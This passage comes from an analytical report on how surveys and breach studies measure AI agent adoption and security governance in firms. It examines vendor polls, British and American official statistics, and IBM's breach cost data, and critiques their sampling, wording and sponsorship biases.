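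Survey results differ even for a single control, such as giving every agent a separate identity. EMA found that 54.5% of firms required and enforced this, VentureBeat found 32%, and Gravitee's November poll found 17%, according to DIGIT. VentureBeat let respondents choose more than one answer, so some may have reported both separate identities for every agent and shared logins for many of them.

### The respondent's job

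Okta's two surveys suggest that job title affects the answer. In the March survey, 90% of executives were confident in their organisation's visibility into AI tools. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), which polled more than 300 security chiefs and security executives, fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what the agents could reach and what they had authority to do. The security chiefs were asked a harder question, but they are also the people who would have to find a missing agent.

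Employees gave a less favourable account than executives. In Okta's March survey, 65% of executives called their AI policies very clear, compared with 43% of office workers. Of the workers, 52% had used AI tools without approval. The workers and executives may not have come from the same firms, so these figures cannot show how often executives were wrong about their own firms.

Splunk's respondents worked in IT operations and engineering, and 42% said their main difficulty in monitoring AI was that another team was responsible for it. Some of the 38% who reported no clear ownership may not have known who the owner was.

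### Research on survey error

Many online surveys use opt-in panels, pools of people who volunteered to answer questions, usually for payment. Some members rush through to get paid. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Pew Research Center, 2024) describes a test in which researchers asked panel members whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Among respondents under 30, 12% said yes, when the true share is practically zero.

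Panels of executives may contain fewer people who say yes to everything than panels of young adults, but such people can still greatly inflate estimates of rare events. Suppose 12% of respondents say yes to everything and 10% of the others have actually had an agent incident. The survey will report 12 + 0.88 × 10, or about 21%, which is roughly double the true share and close to NeuralTrust's result. But careless answers cannot explain the highest figures, because about 87% of respondents would have to say yes to everything to turn a true share of 10% into 88%.

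NeuralTrust collected its answers anonymously, so nobody can check afterwards whether a respondent was a security chief. Okta used an outside firm to recruit respondents and a double-blind design, which normally keeps the sponsor's name from respondents. That should discourage them from giving the answers the sponsor hopes for, but Okta could still choose which questions to ask.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices and found that industry-sponsored ones reported favourable results about 27% more often than others. Standard checks of study quality did not account for the difference, so sponsors may influence results through decisions that those checks miss, such as what to compare. A security vendor makes a similar decision when it chooses whether to ask about "incidents" or "incidents and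 suspicions", and that choice may also affect its results. The medical evidence does not show how large the effect is in security polls.

The best-known criticism of security surveys is *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research. It argues that a handful of unverified answers determines most published estimates of cybercrime losses. Few people lose money, and a few of those lose a great deal, so one false or mistaken answer can dominate a total. In the paper's example, one person claiming a $50,000 loss in a survey of 1,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate for 200 million adults. Errors do not cancel out, because respondents can exaggerate a loss without limit but cannot report one below zero.

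This criticism applies fully to averages and totals, such as Gravitee's estimate of 3 million agents. It applies less to yes-or-no questions, where one false answer among 1,000 changes the result by only 0.1 percentage points. NeuralTrust's cost figures are also weak because they are respondents' guesses about what a major incident would cost, and most of those respondents had never had one. Its summary nevertheless places these figures directly after its count of real incidents.

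### Agreement between surveys

Despite their flaws, nearly all of these surveys found substantial numbers of firms with incidents and weak controls, even though different companies ran them in different months with different respondents. This agreement would be strong evidence if the surveys' errors were independent, because independent errors tend to cancel.

Averaging several surveys reduces their random errors but not the errors they share. Suppose the true share of firms with an incident is 20%, and every survey overstates it by 30 points because firms with incidents are more willing to answer and sponsors prefer broad questions. Each survey also has a random error of about 10 points. Averaging eight surveys would reduce the random error to about 3.5 points, but the average would still be near 50%, so readers would see a precise and apparently well-confirmed result that was about 30 points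 too high.

The eight surveys share several likely sources of error. They rely on unverified accounts from people who chose to take part, and most of their sponsors sell products to fix the gaps the surveys report. VentureBeat, the main exception on sponsorship, still found that only 32% of firms gave every agent its own identity, which makes it harder to attribute the finding of incomplete controls to vendor bias alone. However, its respondents were also self-selected, and most buy or recommend AI products.

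Some results, like Gravitee's on approval, also reflect badly on the respondents, who had little reason to invent them. In Zorz's article, 84% of respondents claimed visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. EMA also found high general confidence alongside weaker specific practice. Part of this gap comes from the wording of the questions, since people agree more readily that they have "visibility" than that they can audit "every" action. But by their own specific answers, about half of Zorz's respondents still lack a complete record.

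The repeated findings therefore support only the conclusion that many firms with agents lack at least one important control, not any particular percentage for all firms. Government statistical agencies survey randomly selected firms, which avoids some of the errors industry surveys share, and they generally find much lower adoption.

### Trends that reverse

Measuring a lag requires a trend, and trends from small surveys can be erratic. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG polled American executives about agents every quarter in 2025. *Context Engineering* (Vishnyakova, 2026) gives the share deploying agents as 11% in the first quarter, 42% in the third and 26% in the fourth, with a sample of 130.

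If each quarter's sample was about that size, the margin of error for the difference between the last two results is 11 points. The fall was 16 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Vishnyakova attributes the fall to leaders moving from pilots to production-grade systems. If so, some executives who counted a pilot as "deploying" agents in the third quarter no longer did so in the fourth, and their firms may have been using as many agents as before.

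Okta's figures show how changing the question can produce the opposite trend. Okta describes it as significant progress that 10% of organisations had a well-developed strategy for managing non-human identities (the logins of software and agents) in its previous survey, while 53% had an established strategy for AI deployment in 2026. These figures measure different things, since a firm could easily have a plan for introducing AI but none for managing its agents' logins.

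VentureBeat's results changed almost as abruptly over a few weeks. The share of its respondents using OpenAI's security controls for their agents rose from 26% in April and May 2026 to 51% in June. The two waves had 110 and 107 respondents and used differently worded questions. VentureBeat concluded only that firms prefer their AI supplier's own controls to specialist products, which both waves support.

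A level gap calculated from such a series would swing just as much, even if security controls did not change. If 20% of firms had a given control throughout 2025, KPMG's adoption figures would put the gap at minus 9 points in the first quarter, 22 in the third and 6 in the fourth. The time lag would also be hard to measure. Adoption rose above 30% between the first and third quarters and fell back below it by the fourth, so there is no single date from which to count the months until a control reached 30%.

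## Government business surveys in Britain and the United States

Government statisticians approach a random sample of firms and weight the answers to match the real mix of firm sizes and industries. In Britain they have begun to ask about security practices for AI, but official questions in either country hardly ever mention agents.

### Security practices for AI in British firms

The British government surveys businesses about cyber security every year. For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the polling company Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. DSIT, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has since handed the survey to another department. The sample leaves out sole traders, public bodies and firms with no online presence. In each firm, Ipsos spoke to the person with most responsibility for cyber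 security.

For the first time, Ipsos also asked about AI. Of all businesses, 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were in the process of adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Among businesses in these three groups, 24% said they had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks of using AI, 38% planned to introduce them within 12 months and 31% had no plans to. Charities gave similar answers (27%, 37% and 28%).

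It is easy to misread the 24% as the share of AI users with controls, but almost a third of the businesses in the group had not yet adopted any AI. The share among actual adopters has an upper limit:

24% of 31% = 7.4% of all businesses

7.4 ÷ 21 = 35% of adopters

The 35% figure is correct only if none of the businesses still adopting or considering AI had security practices. If they had them at the same rate as adopters, the share among adopters would be 24%. It could be below 24% if cautious firms write their rules before adopting AI. Adopters have more reason to have controls, so a figure between 24% and 35% seems most likely.

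The level gap is therefore at least 13.6 points (21 − 7.4), and between 13.6% and 21% of all businesses used AI without security practices for it. That is roughly 190,000 to 300,000 of Britain's about 1.4 million businesses with employees.

These figures have a moderate sampling error. DSIT calculates in the survey's technical report that weighting reduces the effective sample from 2,112 interviews to 1,376. Since only 31% of businesses qualified for the second question, the margin of error on the 24% is about 4 points. The upper limit for adopters could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 41%. DSIT also warns that organisations may give answers that flatter them, so the true share with practices may be lower than reported.

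Many of these firms have little security of any kind, so a low share does not necessarily mean that AI adoption has outpaced security. Only 30% of all businesses had carried out a cyber risk assessment, and 25% had a formal incident response plan. However, 73% restricted administrator rights, a general control that can also limit what an AI tool does. Some adopters also had little AI to control, such as a small firm that told Ipsos its only AI was a tightly restricted chatbot on its website.

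DSIT's 24% is not directly comparable with the 21% of firms that reported mature agent governance to Deloitte. DSIT set a much lower standard by counting any practice, and about four-fifths of British employers have fewer than ten staff.

### A test of the time lag

This survey is unusually useful because the 38% who planned security practices gave a deadline. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport now runs the *Cyber security breaches survey*, and the 2026/2027 edition is the first chance to see whether firms did what they planned.

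The best way to check is to count firms as a share of all businesses:

already had practices: 24% × 31% = 7.4%

planned them within 12 months: 38% × 31% = 11.8%

total if every firm keeps its plan: 19.2%

Measuring practices as a share of firms interested in AI would be misleading, because that group is likely to grow. If it grew from 31% to 40% of businesses and the newcomers had no practices, the share with practices would be 48% (19.2 ÷ 40). Firms would appear to have missed the planned 62% (24 + 38), even though every firm had kept its plan.

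The new wave should also give a minimum for the time lag at 21%, the share of firms that had adopted AI by autumn 2025. Even if every firm that plans to introduce practices does so, only 19.2% will have them a year later, so the lag will exceed a year unless some firms without plans, or some firms new to AI, also introduce them. If only half of the plans succeed, the share will be 13.3%, and at that pace it would not reach 21% until about early 2028, more than two years after adoption did.

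American firms seem to predict their use of AI fairly reliably. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that about 9% of firms expected in early 2025 to be using AI within six months, and that adoption in June matched this. Firms were slightly too optimistic the following winter, when they expected adoption to reach 22% within six months. It stood at 19.8% in early May 2026. Firms' plans for security may be less reliable, because security work brings no immediate benefit and may be easier to postpone.

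Security controls can also become less common. Among small businesses in DSIT's survey, the share with a formal cyber security policy fell from 59% to 52% in a year, and the share that had assessed their cyber risks fell from 48% to 41%.

The test has limits. Ipsos draws a new sample every year, so DCMS can compare the totals but cannot tell whether a particular firm carried out its plan. DSIT's Cyber Security Longitudinal Survey, a separate series on larger organisations, ended in 2025. There is also no earlier figure to compare against, because DSIT's *AI cyber security survey* (2024) covered the security of AI that businesses had deployed only in selected sectors. The comparison will work only if DCMS keeps the wording of both AI questions.

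### Policies and practices

DSIT's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) covers a different control, AI policies. Ipsos interviewed 4,450 businesses, including sole traders, between October 2025 and January 2026. Among those that used AI, 17% had a policy or guidelines on it (5% formal and written, 12% informal).

About 83% of AI-using businesses had no policy or did not know of one. The survey's executive summary mistakenly gives 17% as the share with no policy. According to the questionnaire in DSIT's technical report, firms chose between a formal written policy, an informal one and none, and the first two answers add up to 17%.

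Among firms using AI, 56% of large firms had a formal written policy, compared with 22% of medium-sized firms, 17% of small ones, 8% of firms with up to nine employees and 3% of sole traders. The margin of error on the 56% is about 9 percentage points, because Ipsos interviewed only 136 large firms and not all of them used AI.

A policy is a weaker control than a security practice. A policy sets rules for staff, such as which AI tools they can use and which client data they must keep out of them, but a firm can email it to them and never check whether anyone follows it. A security practice is something the firm does, such as limiting which files an AI tool can open or checking its logs. A firm can also have a practice without a written policy. For example, its IT supplier may block unapproved AI tools.

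Only 62% of the policies covered AI access to the firm's data and files, so about 10.5% of AI-using businesses (62% of the 17% with a policy) had guidance on this. Meanwhile, 21% had integrated AI into their existing systems, for example by using Microsoft Copilot within Microsoft 365 or AI features in a customer database. Even if every firm with data-access guidance was among that 21%, about half of the firms with integrated AI had none.

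This is one of the clearest gaps in the official data, because both figures cover the same firms and concern what AI can access. But many of these firms are sole traders, who have no staff to guide. Among large firms, 57% had integrated AI and roughly two-thirds had some kind of policy. The same calculation suggests that at least a quarter of the large firms with integrated AI had no guidance on data access, though the sample was small.

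### Estimates of AI adoption

A level gap depends as much on the adoption figure as on the control figure, and official adoption figures vary widely. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported in *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026) that 35% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from 12% in September 2023. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 firms with at least five employees, found that 16% used AI in early 2025.

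Allen compares two American surveys. The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to a large random sample of firms, and about 20,000 answer each time. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which 1,032 executives answered questions about AI.

| Survey | Fieldwork | What counts as using AI | All firms covered | Firms with 250 or more staff |
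|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, AI adoption | Feb–May 2025 | Uses at least one of several AI technologies | 16% | 36% |
| DSIT, cyber security | Aug–Dec 2025 | Has adopted some AI tools | 21% | 45% |
| DSIT, business data | Oct 2025–Jan 2026 | Uses AI for any purpose, including free tools | 41% of firms that handle digital data, about 35% of all firms | 82% of those that handle digital data |
| ONS | June 2026 | Uses at least one of several AI technologies | 35% (ten or more staff) | 49% |
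| Census Bureau | Dec 2025 | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% | 37% (May 2026) |
| Atlanta Fed, from Allen | Nov 2025 | Uses any of seven AI technologies | 69%, or 78% weighted by employment | – |

Two DSIT surveys from late 2025 put AI use by large firms at 45% and 82%, even though Ipsos ran both in overlapping months and drew both samples from the same commercial database. The most likely cause is the wording. Ipsos asked the cyber security sample whether their organisation had adopted AI tools, and asked the business data sample what they used AI for, such as researching information or drafting reports. A finance director who sometimes uses ChatGPT instead of a search engine could truthfully answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

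The American figures of 18% and 78% differ partly because the first is a share of firms, while the second estimates the share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56.2% of workers, so they count for far more in the second figure.

Allen attributes much of the difference to this and to the samples, since 27% of the executives worked at firms of that size, compared with 2% of the Census Bureau's respondents. But other official figures suggest that firm size explains less than half of the gap. When Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) weighted the Census Bureau's results by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the 18% rose only to 32%. That leaves a 46-point gap between two figures weighted the same way. Reweighting by size could not close it, because only 37% of firms in the largest size group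 used AI.

Most of the difference must therefore come from the questions and the people who answered them. The Atlanta Fed's list of technologies includes robotics and autonomous vehicles, while the Census Bureau asks about AI in general, and only about its use in the past two weeks. Allen also notes that senior leaders may feel pressure to report using AI. He recommends the Census Bureau's figure for the share of firms that use AI, and treats the Atlanta Fed's as an upper limit on the share of workers with access to it.

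The Census Bureau has also changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", a wording meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It now asks about use in any business function. Allen's growth figures imply that the rate of AI use was just under 10% in September 2025. By December, under the new question, the rate was 18%. In manufacturing it rose by 159%, probably because many manufacturers used AI in the office but not on the production line.

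This change to the question could badly distort the measured lag. Adoption under the old question had grown by 3.9 points in a year, and at that pace would have taken about two more years to reach 18%. An analyst's choice of question could therefore move the lag's starting date by about two years, which may be longer than the lag itself.

Most of the randomly selected firms do not reply. About 7% of eligible firms answered the business data survey, 9% answered the AI adoption survey and 27% answered the ONS survey. The Census Bureau gets replies from roughly one in ten of the firms it contacts. If firms that use AI are more willing to answer, these surveys overstate adoption, and weighting by size and industry would not fully correct this. In early interviews for the AI adoption survey, some firms without AI felt that the subject was irrelevant to them, so as a precaution DSIT's researchers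 rewrote the introduction to mention technology instead of AI.

### Employees who use AI when their firms do not

Official figures from both countries look like evidence of shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without their organisation's approval. In the United States, Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. In Britain, the ONS found that 55% of employees and 35% of businesses used AI.

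The two American figures show that at least 5% of firms reported no AI use even though their workers were using it. The true share is higher, because some firms used AI in a business function while no workers used it for their tasks. But the firm gave both answers, so the person who replied knew about the workers' use. The firm may have approved this use, since a manager who lets staff draft letters with a chatbot might not regard this as the firm using AI. Both figures would miss any AI use that managers had not noticed.

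The British business and employee figures have different bases, so they can differ even without unapproved use. If three firms with 200 employees each use AI and seven firms with ten employees each do not, only 30% of the firms use AI, but they employ about 90% of the workers, all of whom could be using approved tools. The ONS employee figure also includes self-employed people and counts use for education as well as work. The business figure excludes the finance industry, public administration, and publicly provided health and education, whose staff appear in the employee figure.

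Other surveys do not show this difference. The ONS cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that found about 36% of British workers use AI, almost the same as the 35% of businesses that use it. In the United States, Allen reports that 41% of workers use generative AI for their jobs, while 54% work at firms that use large language models.

Matching figures would not rule out shadow AI either. A firm that has approved Microsoft Copilot counts as a user even if half its staff paste documents into an unapproved chatbot. To measure shadow AI, statisticians would have to ask employees which tools they use and check whether their employers had approved those tools. Allen thinks unapproved use no longer explains much of the difference between surveys, although it may still be a serious problem for organisations.

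### Agents in official statistics

The main limit of all these surveys is that they count a business as an AI user whether it runs an agent with access to its bank account or asks a chatbot for a slogan. A business that only asks for slogans may have no AI security practices because it hardly needs them. The British gap of at least 13.6 points therefore does not measure the gap in agent governance, which could be larger or smaller.

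DSIT's AI adoption survey is the exception, because it has a figure for agents. In early 2025, 7% of firms using AI used "agentic AI", or about 1% of all firms with five or more employees. The 7% rests on 59 firms, and some of those probably had no agents in the sense used here. DSIT defined agentic AI as systems that carry out tasks, make decisions and act autonomously, and gave autonomous vehicles and robotic process automation as examples. Robotic process automation is software that repeats a fixed series of steps, such as copying invoices from one program to another, and it need not use an AI model.

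The detailed answers also suggest that the total includes older automation. About 13% of the 59 firms had used their system for more than two years, or since before spring 2023, when agents built on language models were very new. Agentic AI was most common in agriculture, mining, manufacturing and energy, where firms are more likely to have automated machinery. In follow-up interviews, few businesses knew the term and very few could define it.

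Even with this broad definition, the official figure is far below the vendors'. Gravitee reported in December 2025 that 80.9% of technical teams were at least testing agents, while DSIT found that 36% of large firms used any AI technology in early 2025. Agent use grew quickly during 2025, but for both figures to be typical of large firms, it would have had to spread to most of them within months. More likely, Gravitee's respondents were much keener on AI than the average large firm.

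The business data survey has a newer question about automated decision-making, which DSIT defined as tools or systems that make decisions without human involvement. Only 5% of AI-using businesses, and 8% of large ones, reported any. This is a poor substitute for a count of agents, because a program that automatically rejects loan applications would qualify even if it could take no other action, while an agent that asks a clerk to approve each refund might not.

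None of these surveys links the use of agents to security controls. The Census Bureau's latest set of extra AI questions covers 15 business functions, staff training, changes to workflows and new investment, but the bureau's description of them mentions no security measures. The ONS is exploring ways to measure "agentic workflows" and aims to settle its priorities for measuring AI by March 2027. An official British series on agents may therefore start after many large firms have adopted them, and it would then miss the early adoption data needed to measure any lag.

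## The IBM breach cost studies of 2025 and 2026

IBM's yearly *Cost of a Data Breach* study covers only firms that have had a breach, whereas vendor polls and government surveys ask firms in general which controls they have. IBM added questions about AI governance in 2025 and repeated most of them in 2026. Showing that weak AI governance leads to breaches would require a comparison with firms that had no breach, though writers often cite the IBM results as evidence that it does.

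### How the Ponemon Institute builds the study

The Ponemon Institute, a privacy and security research firm, does the fieldwork. IBM sponsors the study, analyses the data and publishes the results. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that IBM also sells the kinds of identity, encryption and automation products that the findings favour.

For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), Ponemon recruited 600 organisations in 16 countries and regions that had a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. IBM counts as a breach any event that may have exposed confidential records, such as customers' names and card numbers. Ponemon left out very small and very large breaches, so those studied ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 records. Its researchers held 3,470 interviews, about six per organisation, with people who knew about the breach, including security staff, finance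 heads and chief executives. The 2026 edition draws on 3,558 interviews with 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026.

The costs are estimates and do not come from the firms' accounts. Ponemon divides them into four activities: detecting and investigating the breach, notifying regulators and the people affected, dealing with the aftermath (help desks, legal fees, fines), and lost business. Interviewees mark a point on a number line instead of giving an exact sum, which protects confidentiality and persuades more people to answer. In 2025, lost business made up $1.38 million of the $4.44 million average. It is probably the hardest part to estimate, since someone has to judge how many customers left because of the breach. Ponemon excludes the largest breaches, which reduces the risk that one very large answer will dominate the average.

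Ponemon does not select organisations at random, so IBM warns readers not to calculate margins of error. Nobody tested whether the organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did. IBM believes the sample favours organisations with more mature security programmes, so the lack of AI governance could be greater than the study suggests, although ComplexDiscovery cautions that other biases could have the opposite effect.

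### The two years side by side

| Measure | Group described | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of an AI model or application | All breached organisations | 13% | 21% |
| No proper AI access controls | Organisations with a breach of AI | 97% | 92% |
| No finished AI governance policy | All breached organisations | 63% | 68% |
| Security incident involving shadow AI | All breached organisations | 20% | 43% |
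| Approval required before AI goes live | Organisations with AI governance in place | 45% | 38% |
| Average cost of a breach involving shadow AI | Organisations with such a breach | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |

The 2025 figures all come from IBM's full report. For 2026, IBM (2026) announced that "more than 20%" of organisations had a breach of AI, and IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) gives the 92%. ComplexDiscovery gives the other 2026 figures from the full report. Summaries by two law firms, Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) and Alston & Bird (2026), give the same numbers where they overlap. Baker Donelson describes the 68% as a share of organisations with an AI incident, but ComplexDiscovery and Alston & Bird describe it as a share of all breached organisations. The second description is more likely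 to be right, because IBM's 63% in 2025 was a share of all breached organisations.

**Breaches of AI.** The 13% in 2025 and 21% in 2026 are shares of organisations that had a breach of some kind, not of all organisations. If one firm in ten had a breach in a year, 13% of those would be 1.3% of all firms, so these figures are not comparable with Gravitee's 88%. They also cover every kind of AI model and application, with no separate count for agents. Part of the rise could be due to firms getting better at recognising breaches of AI. In 2025 another 8% did not know whether their breach had involved their AI. If it had for all of them, which is unlikely, the 2025 share would also have been 21%.

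**Policies.** The 68% combines firms with no policy and firms still writing one. The share with no policy fell from 41% to 35%, while the share with a policy in development rose from 22% to 33%, so more firms had started on a policy but fewer had finished one. Some may have reopened a chatbot policy to cover agents, but nobody can tell because Ponemon studies different organisations each year.

IBM also stated in 2025 that 87% of organisations had no policies or processes to reduce AI risk, which contradicts its own finding that about a third regularly audited their AI models. The 63% figure is safer to quote.

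**Approval.** This is the study's closest measure of security review, and its base is easy to miss. In 2025 IBM gave the 45% as a share of the organisations that had a finished AI policy, which were 37% of the total:

2025: 45% × 37% = 17% of all breached organisations, or about 100

Few-Wiegratz (2026), in *Shadow AI Data Breach Cost 2026*, gives the 38% as a share of organisations "enforcing AI governance". If that again means those with a finished policy, now 32% of the total, the result is:

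2026: 38% × 32% = 12% of all breached organisations, or about 73

Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports the same 38% without stating which group it is a percentage of. If it were a share of all 602 organisations, approval would have more than doubled, from 17% to 38%. Few-Wiegratz's version is more plausible, because both articles present the 38% as a fall from 45%.

In 2025 Ponemon asked whether the organisation had "experienced a security incident involving shadow AI". Of the 600 organisations, 20% said yes, 69% said no and 11% were unsure. IBM (2025) announced this as one in five organisations having a breach "due to" shadow AI, which is a stronger claim than the question supports. An organisation could answer yes because an employee had pasted a contract into an unapproved chatbot, even if its breach was the theft of a laptop holding customer records. Cybersecurity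 Dive (2026) describes the 43% as a share of security incidents, but if Ponemon kept the same question, it is a share of organisations.

Unsure respondents can't account for the full rise, because the 2025 share would have been 31% even if all of them had had an incident. Growing familiarity with the term "shadow AI" could explain some of the rise, since a security chief who had barely heard of shadow AI in 2024 would be more likely a year later to look for it and to classify an incident that way.

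The 2026 study has little on agents, but IBM reports that half of the breached organisations had deployed them to hunt for threats and to respond to and contain attacks. Only 40% used access controls on their AI models and data, so at least 10% (50 − 40), and possibly as many as 50%, had security agents but no such controls. The people running these agents work in or alongside the teams that would normally review other departments' agents. The count excludes agents in departments such as sales and finance, so the gap for all agents could be larger.

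### The extra cost of shadow AI

In 2025, IBM published two figures for the extra breach cost associated with shadow AI. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $4.63 million on average, about $190,000 more than the $4.44 million average for all breaches. The press release featured a larger figure, $670,000, which is the difference between the average breach cost at organisations with a high level of shadow AI ($4.74 million) and at those with a low level or none ($4.07 million).

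The $670,000 is the difference between the average breach cost of organisations with "high" shadow AI ($4.74 million) and that of the rest ($4.07 million), not the cost of a shadow AI incident. For these averages to combine into the overall $4.44 million, about 55% of the organisations must have been in the "high" group. Only 20% reported a shadow AI incident, so most of the "high" group had no known incident. Company size may explain some of the difference, because a big company is likely to have more unapproved tools than a small one and a more expensive breach, whatever caused it.

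IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) reports an average cost of $4.99 million across all breaches. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $400,000 more than that, roughly double the difference in 2025. Because the overall average includes the shadow AI breaches, the gap between them and other breaches is larger. If the 43% of breaches that involved shadow AI averaged $5.39 million, the rest must have averaged about $4.69 million, a difference of $700,000. The same calculation for 2025 gives about $240,000. The $700,000 is close to the earlier $670,000 only by coincidence, since the two figures compare different groups.

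Few-Wiegratz, writing for a company that sells AI governance software, emphasises that the average cost of a shadow AI breach rose by $760,000, from $4.63 million to $5.39 million. The average for all breaches rose by $550,000 over the same year, so only about $210,000 of the increase is specific to shadow AI.

### Firms without a breach

IBM stated in its 2025 press release that ungoverned AI systems are "more likely to be breached". The most striking supporting figure is that 97% of the organisations with a breach of AI lacked proper access controls. This figure supports the claim only if missing controls are less common at other firms. Nearly all of the breached organisations also used email, for example, but that does not link email to the breaches, because firms with no breach use it too.

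Suppose 10,000 firms use AI, and 100 of them have a breach of their AI systems in one year. Of those 100 firms, 97 lacked access controls. If 90% of all the firms lacked those controls, the breach rate would be 1.08% for firms without them (97 of 9,000) and 0.3% for firms with them (3 of 1,000), so a firm without controls would be 3.6 times as likely to have a breach. But if 97% of all the firms lacked controls, both rates would be 1% (97 of 9,700 and 3 of 300), so firms with and without controls would be equally likely to have a breach.

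In general, let p be the share lacking controls among affected firms, and b the share lacking them among all firms. Then:

risk ratio = (p / b) / ((1 − p) / (1 − b))

If a share r of all firms has a breach of AI, the breach rate is r × p / b among firms without controls and r × (1 − p) / (1 − b) among firms with them. Dividing the first rate by the second cancels r, so an analyst can calculate the ratio without knowing how common breaches of AI are, but still needs b.

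| Share of all firms lacking controls (b) | Risk ratio with p = 97% (2025) | Risk ratio with p = 92% (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21.6 | 7.7 |
| 80% | 8.1 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 97% | 1.0 | 0.4 |

A ratio below 1 would mean that firms with controls were breached at a higher rate. The five-point fall in p has a large effect on the ratio because the share of affected firms with controls rose from 3% to 8%. If b was 90% in both years, the ratio fell from 3.6 to 1.3. If b fell from 90% to 80%, the ratio fell only to 2.9.

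The 97% is also based on only 78 organisations (13% of 600), of which about 76 lacked proper controls and two had them. With b at 90%, the ratio is 4.2 if two organisations had controls (the 3.6 comes from the rounded 97%), 2.8 if three did and 2.1 if four did. One security chief answering differently could therefore have lowered the ratio by a third.

IBM's 2026 study offers a rough value for b, though only within its sample. In the study, 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data, so 60% did not. About 116 of the 361 organisations without controls had a breach of AI (32%), compared with about 10 of the 241 with them (4%), a ratio of 7.7. This supports IBM's claim better than the 97% or the 92% alone, but it depends on the two survey questions covering the same controls.

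The 92% and 40% figures may define access controls differently. The 92% refers to "proper" controls, which ComplexDiscovery explains as role-based access and multifactor authentication on the models themselves, while the 40% refers to using any access controls. Staff also have good reason to judge their firm's controls inadequate after attackers have broken into its AI. If 20% of the affected organisations had some controls but judged them inadequate afterwards, p would be 72% on the looser definition and the ratio would drop from 7.7 to 1.7.

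The comparison group is also unusual because every organisation in it had some other breach. Typical firms may have better controls, which would make b lower and the ratio higher. If IBM is right that its sample favours mature organisations, typical firms could instead have worse controls, which would make b higher and the ratio lower. Any organisations in the sample that use no AI would also count as lacking access controls, even though they could not have had their AI breached, which would make the ratio too low.

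Some of the causes IBM reported also suggest that access controls on a model would not have been enough. The most common in 2026 were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and errors in cloud settings (27%). An attacker who takes over a plug-in that already has permission to query the model may not need to get past the model's own login. Even an accurate risk ratio would show only that missing controls are correlated with breaches, since firms that neglect AI access controls may also neglect other defences.

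### Change between the two editions

The study is more useful for measuring change than levels. Ponemon recruits different organisations each year but matches them to earlier samples by industry, headcount, location and size of breach. If the sample always favours well-run organisations by about the same amount, that bias mostly cancels out when two years are compared. Few other sources on AI governance repeat their questions with comparable respondents. Gravitee, for example, may have reworded its incident question between polls.

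The samples still differ by chance. IBM's warning about margins of error applies here too, but the margins for random samples of the same size give a rough idea of how large a change would have to be to be taken seriously.

| Measure | Change, 2025 to 2026 | Margin of error for the change if the samples were random |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of an AI model or application | +8 points | 4.2 points |
| Security incident involving shadow AI | +23 points | 5.1 points |
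| No finished AI governance policy | +5 points | 5.4 points |
| No proper AI access controls, among firms with a breach of AI | −5 points | 6.1 points |
| Approval required, among firms with a finished policy | −7 points | 9.5 points |

Reported incidents rose by far more than chance would explain, while every change in the governance measures was within its margin of error. The figures therefore suggest that governance among breached organisations did not improve, but they are too weak to show that it got worse.

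ComplexDiscovery makes a stronger case for decline by noting that five of the six controls measured in both years became less common. Besides approval, these were AI governance technology and governance frameworks (each down from 39% to 33%), staff training (36% to 30%), and audits for unapproved AI (34% to 29%). Adversarial testing, in which staff attack their own AI to find weaknesses, rose from 22% to 25%.

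Five of the six shares fell, but the falls are not independent evidence, because the same people answered from a single list. That list also changed in 2026, when Ponemon added two catch-all answers and an option for coordination between governance and security teams, which 19% reported. A respondent whose firm had none of the controls may have picked the nearest one in 2025 and a catch-all answer in 2026, which would lower several shares at once without any change at the firm.

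Neither edition provides enough data to calculate a time lag. IBM concluded in 2025 that AI adoption had outpaced oversight, but none of the 50 charts in that report shows how many of the organisations used AI outside their security teams. Without that share, adoption over time cannot be compared with the share of organisations that had a finished policy, which was 37% in 2025 and 32% in 2026. More than half of the organisations in the 2026 study told Ponemon that they planned to invest in AI security and governance tools after their breach, an increase of 88% on the year before. The 2027 edition will show whether organisations act on these plans and will add a third figure for policies.

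## Counting agents from technical records

Survey respondents can report only the agents they know about, so surveys are less reliable for counting unapproved ones. Security companies can instead count agents from telemetry, the records that software collects automatically from customers' cloud accounts, laptops and networks, and some publish the totals. These counts don't depend on respondents' memory or care in answering, but each kind of telemetry covers only part of a company's systems.

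### Where an agent leaves traces

The address-changing agent at the imaginary furniture shop would leave traces in several places. If it runs on a rented cloud server, a scanner with access to the shop's cloud account can list the server, the software on it and the agent's access rights. The scanner would miss agents on staff laptops and agents inside online services the shop subscribes to.

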